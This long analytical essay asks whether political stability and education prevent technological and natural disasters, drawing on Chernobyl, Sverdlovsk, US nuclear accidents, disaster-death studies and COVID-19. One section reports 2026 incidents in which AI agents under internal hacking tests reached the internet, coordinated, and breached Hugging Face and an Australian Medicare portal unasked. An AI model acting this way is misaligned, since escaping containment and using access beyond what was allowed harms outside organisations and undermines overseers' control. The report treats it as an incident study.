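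The reactor had two flaws that made each other worse. Its cooling water absorbed some of the neutrons that keep a nuclear reaction going, so when the water boiled, the reaction sped up and produced more heat and steam. Operators stopped the reaction by lowering control rods into the core, but the rods had graphite sections at the bottom. If the rods had been fully withdrawn, lowering them pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly raised the power there before it fell.

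On the night of the accident, the operators were testing whether the turbine, as it slowed down, could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. They had planned the test for the daytime on 25 April, but the Kyiv grid controller wanted the electricity, so the test slipped by about nine hours to a night shift that had not prepared for it. The reactor's power then dropped too low. To raise it, the operators withdrew most of the control rods, which put the reactor in the state where both flaws were most dangerous. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

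Tests at a reactor in Lithuania showed in 1983 that inserting the control rods to shut it down could increase the power. The design organisation told other plants that it would make changes, but it hadn't made them before the accident at Chernobyl. The operators there did not know that their shutdown button could have this effect. In 1986 an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, relying on what Soviet officials told it, put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 the group revised its judgement and gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to the poor safety culture of the whole Soviet nuclear industry.

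Officials took about 36 hours to begin evacuating Pripyat, the town next to the Chernobyl plant. They did not tell the wider public about the accident until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. About 30 people died within months. Thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, which was treatable in most cases. Estimates of the eventual death toll start at about 4,000 and are still disputed.

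A country can be politically stable in the strict sense because its people have few grievances or because they cannot air them. In the Soviet Union, no newspaper or opposition party could ask what had happened in Lithuania, and an engineer who knew had good reasons to keep quiet.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union was one of three governments that kept the official documents of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Soon after signing it, Soviet leaders secretly expanded their own biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian drug enterprise, did much of the work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, including some of the country's best microbiologists.

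On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people in the Urals, and at least 66 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. Some foreign scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and Meselson went to Sverdlovsk to investigate.

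He and his colleagues published the result in 1994 as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They asked relatives where the victims had been on 2 April and marked the places on a map. Nearly all were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the laboratory in the direction of that day's wind. Sheep and cattle had died along the same line in villages up to 50 kilometres away. The team estimated that the laboratory might have released less than a gram of spores.

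Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote that one shift had removed a clogged filter and the next had started work without it. He heard this from others, so the cause of the leak is less certain than where the anthrax came from. More troubling is his account that the programme afterwards moved its anthrax production to Kazakhstan and expanded it.

Education and political stability made this programme more dangerous. It needed many trained biologists and a state orderly enough to pay them and keep them quiet for two decades. The outside world learned most of what it knows about the programme from defectors and from the political opening that came with the Soviet collapse, which also allowed a worker in Podolsk to take uranium home.

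### Accidents in the American arsenal

The United States had a free press and competitive elections and still came close to disaster with its own nuclear weapons, so Soviet-style secrecy can't be the whole explanation. The Defense Department counts 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961, a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One of the bombs went through most of its arming steps as it fell. A government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

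The political scientist Scott Sagan searched declassified records for such events for his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm connected to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired and sent the pilots of nuclear-armed fighters running to their planes. Their commanders had told them there would be no practice alerts, so the pilots thought war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

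Another of Sagan's cases shows how a safety measure can itself create danger. The United States had a radar station at Thule, in Greenland, to warn of a Soviet missile attack. If commanders lost contact with Thule, they would need to know whether the Soviets had destroyed the station or a cable had failed. The air force therefore kept a bomber circling overhead so that its crew could look and report. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. In January 1968 a fire broke out on board, the crew bailed out, and the plane crashed on the ice about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the base, or if one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost contact with both Thule and the bomber, as they expected to in a Soviet attack.

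No American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. That counts in favour of the engineers who designed the safety devices and the officers who trained the crews, but it is hard to tell how much of the record is due to them and how much to luck. The same is true of the four nuclear states that went through upheaval without losing a weapon.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

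Sagan wanted to test two views of why organisations fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out one of them in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He thought two properties make a system prone to disaster. One is interactive complexity, when parts affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, when one failure leads to the next so quickly that nobody has time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom disrupts the rest. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled.

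Perrow called an accident in such a system "normal" because the system's structure makes it likely sooner or later, even if it is rare. Better management helps only up to a point, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their judgement, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow central rules immediately, and an organisation can't fully do both. Backups can make matters worse, as the bomber over Thule could have done. Perrow concluded that some technologies, including nuclear weapons and nuclear power, were not worth keeping.

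At about the same time, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, were studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. They watched air traffic controllers, the staff of a nuclear power plant and the crews of aircraft carriers. Researchers came to call these high-reliability organisations. Their leaders put safety first, several people checked the same thing, and staff routinely reported small mistakes before they grew. Junior staff could stop an operation if they saw something wrong.

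If Perrow is right, political stability and education should make little difference to the chance of an accident in a complex, tightly coupled system, because even clever, well-trained operators cannot foresee every interaction. A stable, educated country might even have more of these accidents, because it can afford to build more such systems. In the Berkeley research, education matters more, but mostly as constant training for a particular job. Many of the sailors on those flight decks were about 20 years old, few had been to university, and the crew turned over so fast that teaching newcomers never stopped. Political stability would matter because it keeps the budgets and training going, but it would not produce the habits by itself.

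Sagan had expected the American arsenal to support the high-reliability view, but he ended up closer to Perrow. He also emphasised, as neither side had, that units had their own interests and often blamed individuals for an accident or hid it from their superiors, who then learned nothing. La Porte objected that his group had never claimed to know how to guarantee safety. It had described how some organisations manage unusually well, and Perrow could still be right about the rest. The objection is fair, but it leaves the high-reliability view hard to refute, because its supporters can say after any accident that the organisation was not reliable enough.

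Onagawa looks like a high-reliability organisation, though it is limited evidence because it was picked for its success. Daiichi is a poor example of a normal accident, because the flood disabled the generators in a straightforward way and people inside Tepco had calculated that a flood that high could come. Chernobyl fits Perrow's theory better, since several flaws combined within seconds, but the designers knew about the most important one. Sagan's addition explains both accidents well. In each case, somebody in the organisation had the necessary knowledge, but the people who could have acted on it either did not receive it or had reasons to delay.

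### AI agents in other people's systems, 2026

The newest cases involve AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was internally testing the agents' hacking skills, and nobody had told them to attack an outside company.

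OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of the company's teams noticed in late May that agents were communicating with one another and reaching the internet, neither of which they were supposed to do. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, closed the gaps it had found and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know what the other team's observations meant. By 8 July the agents were online again, and in the following days they got into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

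OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published 91 pages. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and the response on 5 July.

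OpenAI then locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. According to *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published that September, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The company also searched its records for similar incidents and found one in Australia that had gone unnoticed for almost eight weeks.

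On 19 June, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company told the agency that runs the portal by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Staff there opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

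Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had reached data on at least five Australian government websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, including one to consider making such reports compulsory. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the review's findings.

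Anthropic, an American rival of OpenAI, disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched for cases involving Australian government websites and found none.

Nobody is known to have died or been hurt in these incidents, so they are much weaker evidence about disasters than Chernobyl or Fukushima, but they are better evidence about detection. Both countries were politically stable in the strict sense, and few companies have more specialists on staff than OpenAI. Even so, OpenAI took almost eight weeks from one team's observations in May to start an investigation that stopped the agents, because the knowledge did not reach the people who needed it. Hugging Face had far less information about those agents but announced the breach first.

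### Do these countries at least recover and learn better?

A country needs money and trained people to have a reactor or an AI company at all, so most accidents with advanced technology will happen in countries that have both. These cases can't show that stability is no help unless we know how often unstable countries would have failed with the same technology. Those who believe in stability and education can also argue that stable, well-educated countries limit the damage from disasters and learn from them, where a poor or chaotic country would not.

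There is some evidence that wealthy, orderly places limit the damage from industrial accidents. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a poisonous gas that killed thousands of people. Much of its safety equipment was switched off or out of order. Eight months later a plant in Institute, West Virginia, with the same American parent company leaked a different chemical. About 135 people went to hospital and nobody died. The gas at Bhopal was far more toxic and the neighbourhood far more crowded, so only part of the difference can be due to American rules and emergency services. India was also a functioning democracy, and its main problems were a lack of money and enforcement.

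Japan learned from Fukushima. In June 2012 its parliament passed a law that replaced both of the old nuclear safety bodies with a more independent one, according to Eco-Business' *Fukushima disaster was man-made, investigation finds*. Several teams investigated the accident, and ten years on, *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), from the private think tank Asia Pacific Initiative, examined what the country had done with the lessons. A government that punished criticism would hardly have allowed such scrutiny. But the parliamentary commission found that Japan's nuclear industry had failed to absorb the lessons of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the country learned them only after a disaster at home.

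The American air force was also slow to end its airborne alert flights. In January 1966 a bomber on one of these flights collided with a tanker plane over Palomares, in Spain. Four hydrogen bombs fell, and two of them scattered plutonium over the countryside. The air force cut back the flights but stopped them only after the crash at Thule two years later.

Unstable countries can also learn from disasters. After Chernobyl, engineers changed the control rods and fuel in the remaining reactors of that type, and they kept improving the reactors through the Soviet collapse and the hard years that followed, partly with Western money. None of those reactors has exploded since. But poverty slowed progress, and Ukraine kept the last reactor at Chernobyl running until 2000 because it needed the electricity.

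OpenAI seems to have learned something within months. On 5 July it fixed the fault it could see and carried on, much as the British laboratory with the leaking pipe had done. By the autumn it was monitoring its training runs in real time, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about a new breach within 48 hours. That is a great improvement on 83 days, but so far the only evidence for it is one case and the company's own word.

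These countries learned all of this after accidents they survived. The death toll at Sverdlovsk was limited to a few dozen partly because anthrax very rarely spreads from person to person. The same Soviet programme also produced smallpox, which does spread that way.

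## Do education and peace reduce deaths when natural disasters strike?

Nuclear crises and reactor meltdowns are too rare to show whether education and stability help on average, but natural disasters are common enough. Storms, floods and earthquakes hit almost every country, whatever its level of stability or education, and their death tolls are usually recorded. Bad government also doesn't cause typhoons, so differences in deaths mostly reflect how many people were exposed and how well they coped.

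Counts of disaster deaths have flaws. Researchers mostly rely on EM-DAT, an international database that lists an event if it kills at least ten people, affects at least a hundred, does significant damage, or leads the government to declare an emergency or ask for foreign help. If everyone leaves a valley before it floods, the flood may never enter the database, and the data will then omit a case where evacuation saved lives. A few catastrophes also account for a large share of all deaths, so researchers usually analyse the logarithm of deaths to keep one enormous cyclone from dominating the result.

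### Schooling and death rates in 125 countries

The best-known evidence for education comes from researchers connected with the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). In *Effects of educational attainment on climate risk vulnerability*, Striessnig, Lutz and Patt (2013) compared disaster deaths per head in 125 countries between 1980 and 2010. They used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. Their measures of development included the parts of the United Nations Human Development Index (education, income and life expectancy), each scored from 0 to 1. Another version of the analysis used the share of women aged 20 to 39 who had been to secondary school.

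| Measure | Coefficient | Deaths after a rise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Education part of the index | −3.63 | about 30% lower |
| Income part of the index | −0.52 | about 5% lower (not statistically significant) |
| Share of young women with secondary schooling | −1.91 | about 17% lower |

The last column follows from the logarithm. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of young women with secondary schooling multiplies expected deaths by *e* to the power of −0.191, or about 0.83. So if 100 people would otherwise have died, the model predicts about 83 deaths.

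The figures are better evidence that development in general saves lives than that schooling does and income does not. Schooling and income rise together, and when a regression includes two closely related measures, the one measured more accurately tends to look more important. Income is hard to measure in countries where many people grow their own food, which may explain why it predicted deaths so poorly even though money buys stronger houses and better hospitals.

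Democracy had a positive coefficient, meaning that more democratic countries recorded more deaths than less democratic countries with similar schooling and income. This may be partly because democracies report deaths more honestly. After an earthquake destroyed the Chinese city of Tangshan in 1976, the government kept the toll of about 240,000 secret for three years. Hiding deaths makes a dictatorship look safer than it is. Some dictatorships may also be good at evacuating people. Hurricane Matthew killed more than 500 people in Haiti in October 2016 and then crossed eastern Cuba, where it killed nobody. Cuba is a one-party state with a well-drilled civil defence system, but it also has near-universal schooling, so we can't tell from a comparison with Haiti which of these saved lives.

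### How schooling might save lives

*Is education a key to reducing vulnerability to natural disasters* (Muttarak and Lutz, 2014) introduced a collection of studies that looked for the link in particular places. Schooling could work directly, because people who read well can follow written warnings and may find it easier to plan ahead. It could also work indirectly, through better health and the income to live somewhere safer. If so, income is partly a mediator, and a regression estimating the total effect of education should not hold it constant.

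In April 2012, large earthquakes off Sumatra set off tsunami warnings on Thailand's Andaman coast. For one of these studies, Muttarak and her colleague Wiraporn Pothisiri asked 557 households there what they had done to prepare. People with more schooling had taken more precautions. Among those who had never been through a disaster, people from more educated households had prepared more. Education may therefore make up for some lack of experience, which would be valuable with an unfamiliar technology. But no destructive tsunami arrived, so the survey measured preparation, not survival.

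Samir K.C. compared communities' losses from floods and landslides in Nepal and found that communities with more schooling tended to lose fewer people and animals. He also interviewed residents, and according to IIASA (2013), more educated people often acted as leaders who spoke up for the community to regional or national authorities. If this is how schooling reduces losses, a few educated people can protect neighbours who never went to school.

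A study of the 2004 tsunami in Sumatra found weaker evidence that education helps people survive. The demographer Elizabeth Frankenberg and her colleagues used a survey taken before the tsunami, so they knew the schooling of both those who died and those who lived. In the worst-hit places, better-educated men were more likely to survive, but education made no clear difference for women. Education mattered more afterwards, when survivors with more schooling were less likely to end up in camps. Five years later, they were also in better psychological health. The tsunami reached much of that coast within half an hour of the earthquake, without any official warning, so schooling couldn't help people act on one.

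The finding about women seems to conflict with the strong link Striessnig et al. found between women's schooling and lower death rates. The two results can both be true. A country that sends its girls to secondary school probably also has working clinics and roads, so women's schooling may be partly a sign of a well-run country.

### A replication that found less

Before the IIASA work, the economists Skidmore and Toya reached a similar conclusion from individual disasters. In *Economic Development and the Impacts of Natural Disasters* (2005, final version 2007), they found smaller losses in countries with higher incomes, more schooling, more trade, more developed financial systems and smaller governments. Across 3,210 disasters between 1960 and 2003, each extra year of average schooling was associated with about 9% fewer deaths per disaster.

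Mercer and Reed (2013) obtained the original data and reproduced the results exactly. When they updated the figures and added disasters up to 2009, the link with schooling became slightly stronger, at about 12% fewer deaths for each additional year of school. They then grouped together all disasters with five or fewer deaths, and all those with a thousand or more, to reduce the effect of extreme values. They also allowed for worldwide improvement over time and for similarities between disasters in the same country. With these changes to the method, the estimate fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant.

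They also compared each country with itself in other years. This removes the influence of lasting differences between countries, such as geography, which could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of education. In this comparison, each extra year of schooling was associated with about 7% *more* deaths. The estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error from about 5% fewer deaths to about 20% more, but that range excludes the original 9% reduction.

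Few people would conclude that schooling increases deaths in floods. Schooling rises slowly, and in most countries at once, so after removing both the lasting differences between countries and the worldwide trend, Mercer and Reed had little variation left to study. Deaths per recorded disaster also misses any benefit from floods that went unrecorded because people were prepared. Mercer and Reed warn that this could hide some of the benefit of development. Still, if schooling had a strong effect, they should have found some sign of it when they followed countries over time, and they didn't.

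The results for income depended on the method. In the version published in 2015, income clearly reduced economic damage but not deaths. *Replication Study*, another version of the paper, found that income reduced both. Neither version found good evidence that schooling reduced economic damage or deaths.

### Institutions and building codes

Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, looked at income, geography and institutions in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had as many natural disasters as poor ones but lost fewer people in them. Democracies and countries with better institutions also lost fewer people. Costa (2012), in *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, lists low corruption and low inequality among the other national traits that researchers had linked to fewer deaths.

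Kahn's finding on democracy conflicts with that of Striessnig and colleagues. The two studies used different countries, years and controls. Democracies also tend to have more schooling, so it matters whether a comparison holds schooling constant. It remains unclear whether democracy by itself saves lives in disasters. It is easier to see how competent, honest government saves lives, especially in earthquakes, where most deaths come from collapsing buildings.

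In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti. The next month, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake, which released about 500 times as much energy, killed roughly 500 in Chile. Haiti's earthquake was shallow and close to the crowded capital, which explains part of the difference. But Chile had also enforced a strict building code for decades, and Haiti had not. Even a tenant with a university degree can't see whether a concrete column contains enough steel, so somebody has to inspect the building during construction.

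Bangladesh shows that a country can greatly reduce disaster deaths without much schooling or political calm. A cyclone killed about 139,000 people there in 1991. Cyclone Sidr, a storm of similar strength, killed about 4,000 in November 2007. At the time, only about half of adults could read, and an unelected, army-backed government ruled under a state of emergency. But the country had built more shelters since 1991 and had tens of thousands of volunteers who carried warnings from door to door. Sidr also came ashore at low tide, partly over a mangrove forest, so the shelters and volunteers don't explain the whole drop in deaths. And because Bangladesh was not in civil war, its experience doesn't show that a country can do this without basic civil order.

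### War and disaster deaths

The case for peace is somewhat stronger. Marktanner, Mienie and Noiset (2015), in *From armed conflict to disaster vulnerability*, estimated that disasters kill 40% more people on average when they follow an armed conflict. They attributed about 14% of the roughly five million disaster deaths between 1961 and 2010, or around 700,000, to earlier armed conflict.

Nicolás Caso, Dorothea Hilhorst and Rodrigo Mena studied 157 countries from 1989 to 2018. Caso's *Unpacking the (complex) armed conflict-disasters nexus* reports that countries with armed conflict had 5% more disasters and 34% more disaster deaths a year. Deaths per million inhabitants, a fairer comparison because it allows for population, were only 16% higher. The researchers found no significant evidence that disasters cause armed conflict. But poverty and weak government make both war and disaster deaths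 more likely, and a comparison between countries can't fully separate their effects from those of conflict.

Hänze (2024), in *When conflict becomes calamity*, tried to avoid this problem by studying one country, the Philippines, which has frequent typhoons and two long insurgencies. He collected deaths from major storms between 2009 and 2019 by province from government reports, and adjusted them for wind, rain and the number of people in each storm's path. He kept only the third of provinces with the most battle deaths, to avoid comparing war zones with peaceful islands. Then he tested whether storm deaths rose in the year after a province had five or more deadly clashes.

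Storm deaths were about 7.9% higher after those violent years, and they also rose in neighbouring provinces. The effect is much smaller than 34% or 40%, probably in part because poverty inflates the comparisons between countries. But Hänze compared heavy fighting with lighter fighting rather than war with peace, so his figure leaves out the damage that decades of insurgency had already done. He says his method reduces confounding but doesn't eliminate it.

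Typhoon Haiyan, which killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines in November 2013, shows how fighting could make a storm deadlier. Families who had fled the communist insurgency were living in illegal settlements around Tacloban, the worst-hit city. Hänze recounts that many suspected the evacuation order was a trick to evict them. Only 3,105 of the city's roughly 220,000 people left early, according to the government. Afterwards the rebels attacked aid convoys, and army checkpoints slowed the remaining convoys. Hänze grants that poverty and weak institutions might explain the whole death toll in this case.

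People also stayed because they didn't understand the official warnings, which used the term "storm surge". Many residents said later that they hadn't known what it meant and would have run if they had heard the word "tsunami". Nearly all adult Filipinos can read, but being able to read the warning wasn't enough for them to understand that the sea was about to flood their houses.

In September 2023, Storm Daniel burst two dams above the Libyan city of Derna, and the water killed at least 5,000 people. Caso and Mena (2023), in *We Could Have Prevented Thousands of Deaths in Libya*, blamed years of war for leaving the country unprepared. Foreign contractors who were due to repair the dams had left when civil war broke out in 2011. The state later set aside money for maintenance but did not spend it, and rival governments came to run the two halves of the country. A Libyan hydrologist had published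 a warning about the dams the year before they burst. Libya had the expertise, and its literacy rate was high for Africa, but no authority acted on the warning.

### From floods to new technologies

Lutz, Muttarak and Striessnig (2014), in *Universal education is key to enhanced climate adaptation*, proposed spending part of the money for climate adaptation on educators instead of engineers. They drew on disaster records for 167 countries over four decades, according to ENN's *Education is a key to climate change adaption*. Part of their reasoning could apply to any new danger. Nobody can say exactly how the climate will change in a given place, and a sea wall is useless if the problem turns out to be drought. Striessnig told IIASA (2014) that schooling helps people adapt to whatever comes. The uncertainty is even greater with an unfamiliar technology, so a general ability to adapt should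 be worth even more.

But the disaster studies are much more relevant to response and recovery than to prevention, and people can respond well only if they know about the danger. In Sverdlovsk in 1979, even highly educated people downwind of the laboratory would not have known that they were breathing anthrax.

More schooling may also stop helping once a population is well educated. In Skidmore and Toya's original data, schooling made no difference to disaster deaths among the rich countries of the OECD, where adults already had ten years of it on average. Mercer and Reed's updated figures show a small benefit there, but it could easily be due to chance. These countries run many of the world's reactors and advanced laboratories. Carbon Brief's *Education is “top priority” for climate change adaptation, study shows* also notes that the benefits of better schools may take several decades to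 appear, because most people get their education when they are young. That is too slow for a technology that changes in a few years.

The findings on war apply more directly to transformative technology. Fighting drives away contractors, interrupts inspections and makes people distrust official warnings. These effects would matter as much at a reactor or a laboratory as at a dam. But the evidence covers only armed conflict, so it doesn't show whether a peaceful country becomes safer when its political parties quarrel less.

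An epidemic resembles an engineered pathogen more closely than a flood does, because each household's precautions also protect other people. COVID-19 let researchers compare schooling with deaths across most of the world during a single disaster.

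## Which national characteristics went with better outcomes in the COVID-19 pandemic?

COVID-19 reached nearly every country within a few months. Comparisons of how countries coped start after the virus had begun to spread, so they provide evidence about response but almost none about prevention.

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, both American, published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how well prepared they were for an epidemic. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. But by July 2022 the United States had the highest COVID-19 death rate of any high-income country, according to Bollyky, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs*. American scientists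 had helped develop the vaccines and the country had plenty of doses early, but many people declined them, and it ranked 66th in the share of people who had completed their first course.

### Trust and infections in 177 countries

The broadest comparison, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), covered 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It treated infections per head separately from the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die. A country can do well on one and badly on the other. Afghanistan had an estimated 988 infections per 1,000 people (uncertainty range about 500 to 1,100), but its young population kept down the share who died. In Portugal, which has many old people, about 17 in every 1,000 infections were fatal.

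To make the comparison fairer, the researchers estimated what each country's figures would have been under average conditions. They adjusted infections for season, altitude, population density, national income and likely earlier exposure to related viruses. They adjusted the fatality ratio mainly for age, which accounted for 46.7% of the variation between countries, and also for income, body weight, smoking and several other health risks.

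Bollyky and his colleagues then tested 28 national characteristics one at a time. The usual 5% threshold is too lax for that many tests. If none of the 28 were related to infections, and the tests were independent, there would still be a 76% chance that at least one would meet it (1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.76). They therefore divided 5% by 28 and counted a result only if its *p*-value, the probability of a link at least that strong arising by chance, was below 0.0018.

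In countries where more people agreed that "most people can be trusted", fewer people caught the virus. This kind of trust accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infections, compared with 7.4% for trust in government, 5.4% for altitude and 4.2% for income. Even with both kinds of trust counted, 60.6% of the variation remained unexplained. The unexplained share may be higher, because the calculation treats the two kinds of trust as unrelated when they probably overlap. Death rates could differ widely even between neighbours, with Bulgaria losing more than four people per 1,000 and Turkey fewer than half as many.

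Less corrupt countries also had fewer infections, though the link was weaker than for trust. State fragility, the listed characteristic closest to political instability, measures whether a state can provide basic services and cope with shocks. It had no significant link with infections or the fatality ratio, and neither did government effectiveness, democracy, populist leadership, income inequality or trust in science. The 28 characteristics did not include schooling.

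These null results are weaker evidence against stability and competent government than they look. Effective governments are mostly in rich countries, so adjusting infections for income probably also removed part of any effect that effective government had. A real but modest effect could also fail to meet the significance threshold of 0.0018.

Scores on the Global Health Security Index and on a similar evaluation run by the World Health Organization (WHO) had no meaningful link with infections or the fatality ratio. Bollyky and colleagues concluded that a high score was neither necessary nor sufficient for success, citing Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic as low scorers that did well. Burundi's good result depends heavily on modelling, because few deaths there enter any official register and its government expelled the WHO's representative in May 2020. It would otherwise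 be a striking case, since the country is very poor and had an attempted coup in 2015.

The researchers calculated that if people in every country had trusted each other at least as much as people in Denmark do, the world might have had 40.3% fewer infections. If they had trusted their governments at least as much as Danes do, it might have had 12.9% fewer. Both figures assume that trust causes the difference. It might do so partly through vaccination, because among richer countries, where vaccines were easy to get, more trusting ones vaccinated more of their people. But trusting countries already had fewer infections in the first ten months of the pandemic, before there was a vaccine. People reduced their movements more in countries with less corruption, but the researchers reported no such link for trust. It is unclear what people in trusting societies did differently in 2020.

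The period also ends too early for some countries. China had the lowest infection rate, about one per 1,000 people, but the virus spread through most of the country within weeks after the government dropped its controls in December 2022.

### Schooling in the American states

The 2023 study by Bollyky and colleagues does include schooling. It compared the 50 American states and Washington, DC, up to July 2022. The states share a currency, a federal government and a vaccine supply, so they differ in fewer ways than countries do. The researchers adjusted death rates for age and for illnesses such as diabetes, then tested other characteristics separately.

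| A state with | Had a death rate |
|---|---|
| 0.3 more years of education than average | 14.3% lower |
| A poverty rate 2.6 points above average | 23.3% higher |
| 10 points more people who trust others | 12.9% lower |
| Better access to good health care (3.3 points on an index) | 18.6% lower |

The effect of schooling looks too large to be real. If less than four extra months of education cut deaths by 14.3%, a full year would cut them by about 40%. Skidmore and Toya found only about 9% fewer deaths per natural disaster for each extra year. Average schooling much more likely reflects other characteristics of a state. Schooling, poverty and access to health care were so closely connected that the COVID-19 researchers preferred to treat them, together with trust, as a "package of traits" and not as separate causes.

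Some of the benefit of schooling may also have come from the jobs it led to rather than from knowledge or judgement. People with less education more often had jobs they couldn't do from home. If a degree protected people by getting them a desk job, sending everyone to university would not have protected everyone, because some people would still have had to drive buses and stock shops.

The pattern had large exceptions. Washington, DC, has a larger share of graduates than any state, but its adjusted death rate was the second highest in the country, after Arizona's. It also has a lot of poverty and inequality. Hawaii, a group of islands that could control who arrived, had the lowest rate, at about a quarter of Arizona's.

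States with higher vaccination rates had fewer deaths, but states that spent more on public health or employed more public health staff per head did not. States that kept more restrictions in place had fewer infections but not significantly fewer deaths, perhaps because old and sick people took precautions whether or not their state required them. The restrictions may also have harmed education, since nine-year-olds' mathematics scores fell further in states with more of them. The researchers could not link that decline to school closures, although their measure of closures was crude.

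### Governors, voters and vaccines

The party of a state's governor made no significant difference to its death rate. Five of the ten states with the lowest adjusted rates, including Vermont and New Hampshire, had Republican governors. But states where more people voted for Donald Trump in 2020 had more infections and more deaths.

In the states that Joe Biden won, those with more doctors and fewer uninsured people also had higher vaccination rates. In the states that Trump won, this link appeared only where average schooling was higher. Education may have made people readier to accept medical advice that had become politically contested. But the evidence is weak, because the comparison includes so few states and better-educated Republican states differ from the others in many ways.

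State averages can't show who died, so the extra deaths in Republican states could in principle all have been among Democrats. Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, avoided this problem by matching 538,159 deaths of people aged 25 and over in Florida and Ohio to voting records from 2017. They determined each person's party by registration in Florida and by recent primary voting in Ohio (CIDRAP, *Political party affiliation linked to excess COVID deaths*).

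One study compared excess mortality, the deaths above the number expected from earlier years, among Republicans and Democrats of similar ages in the same county. Between March 2020 and December 2021, the excess death rate was 2.8 percentage points, or 15%, higher among Republicans. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the two groups differed very little in the first year. Almost all of the gap appeared after vaccines became widely available, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

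Wallace and his co-authors accept that party could be a proxy for other risks, such as chronic illness or a lack of health insurance, Medical Economics (2023) notes. The timing makes that less likely, because Republicans could choose whether to be vaccinated from the spring of 2021, while their health and insurance coverage did not suddenly worsen then. The gap was also wider in counties with lower vaccination rates. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the study had no record of who was vaccinated. The result also may not hold everywhere. Most of the gap came from Ohio, and in Florida the differences were smaller and mostly not statistically significant, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *During the COVID pandemic, Republicans in Ohio and Florida had a higher* (2023).

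Brazil had a similar pattern. Its president, Jair Bolsonaro, played down the pandemic. *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* (de Lima, da Costa and colleagues, 2024) found that towns where he won more votes had higher peaks of excess deaths.

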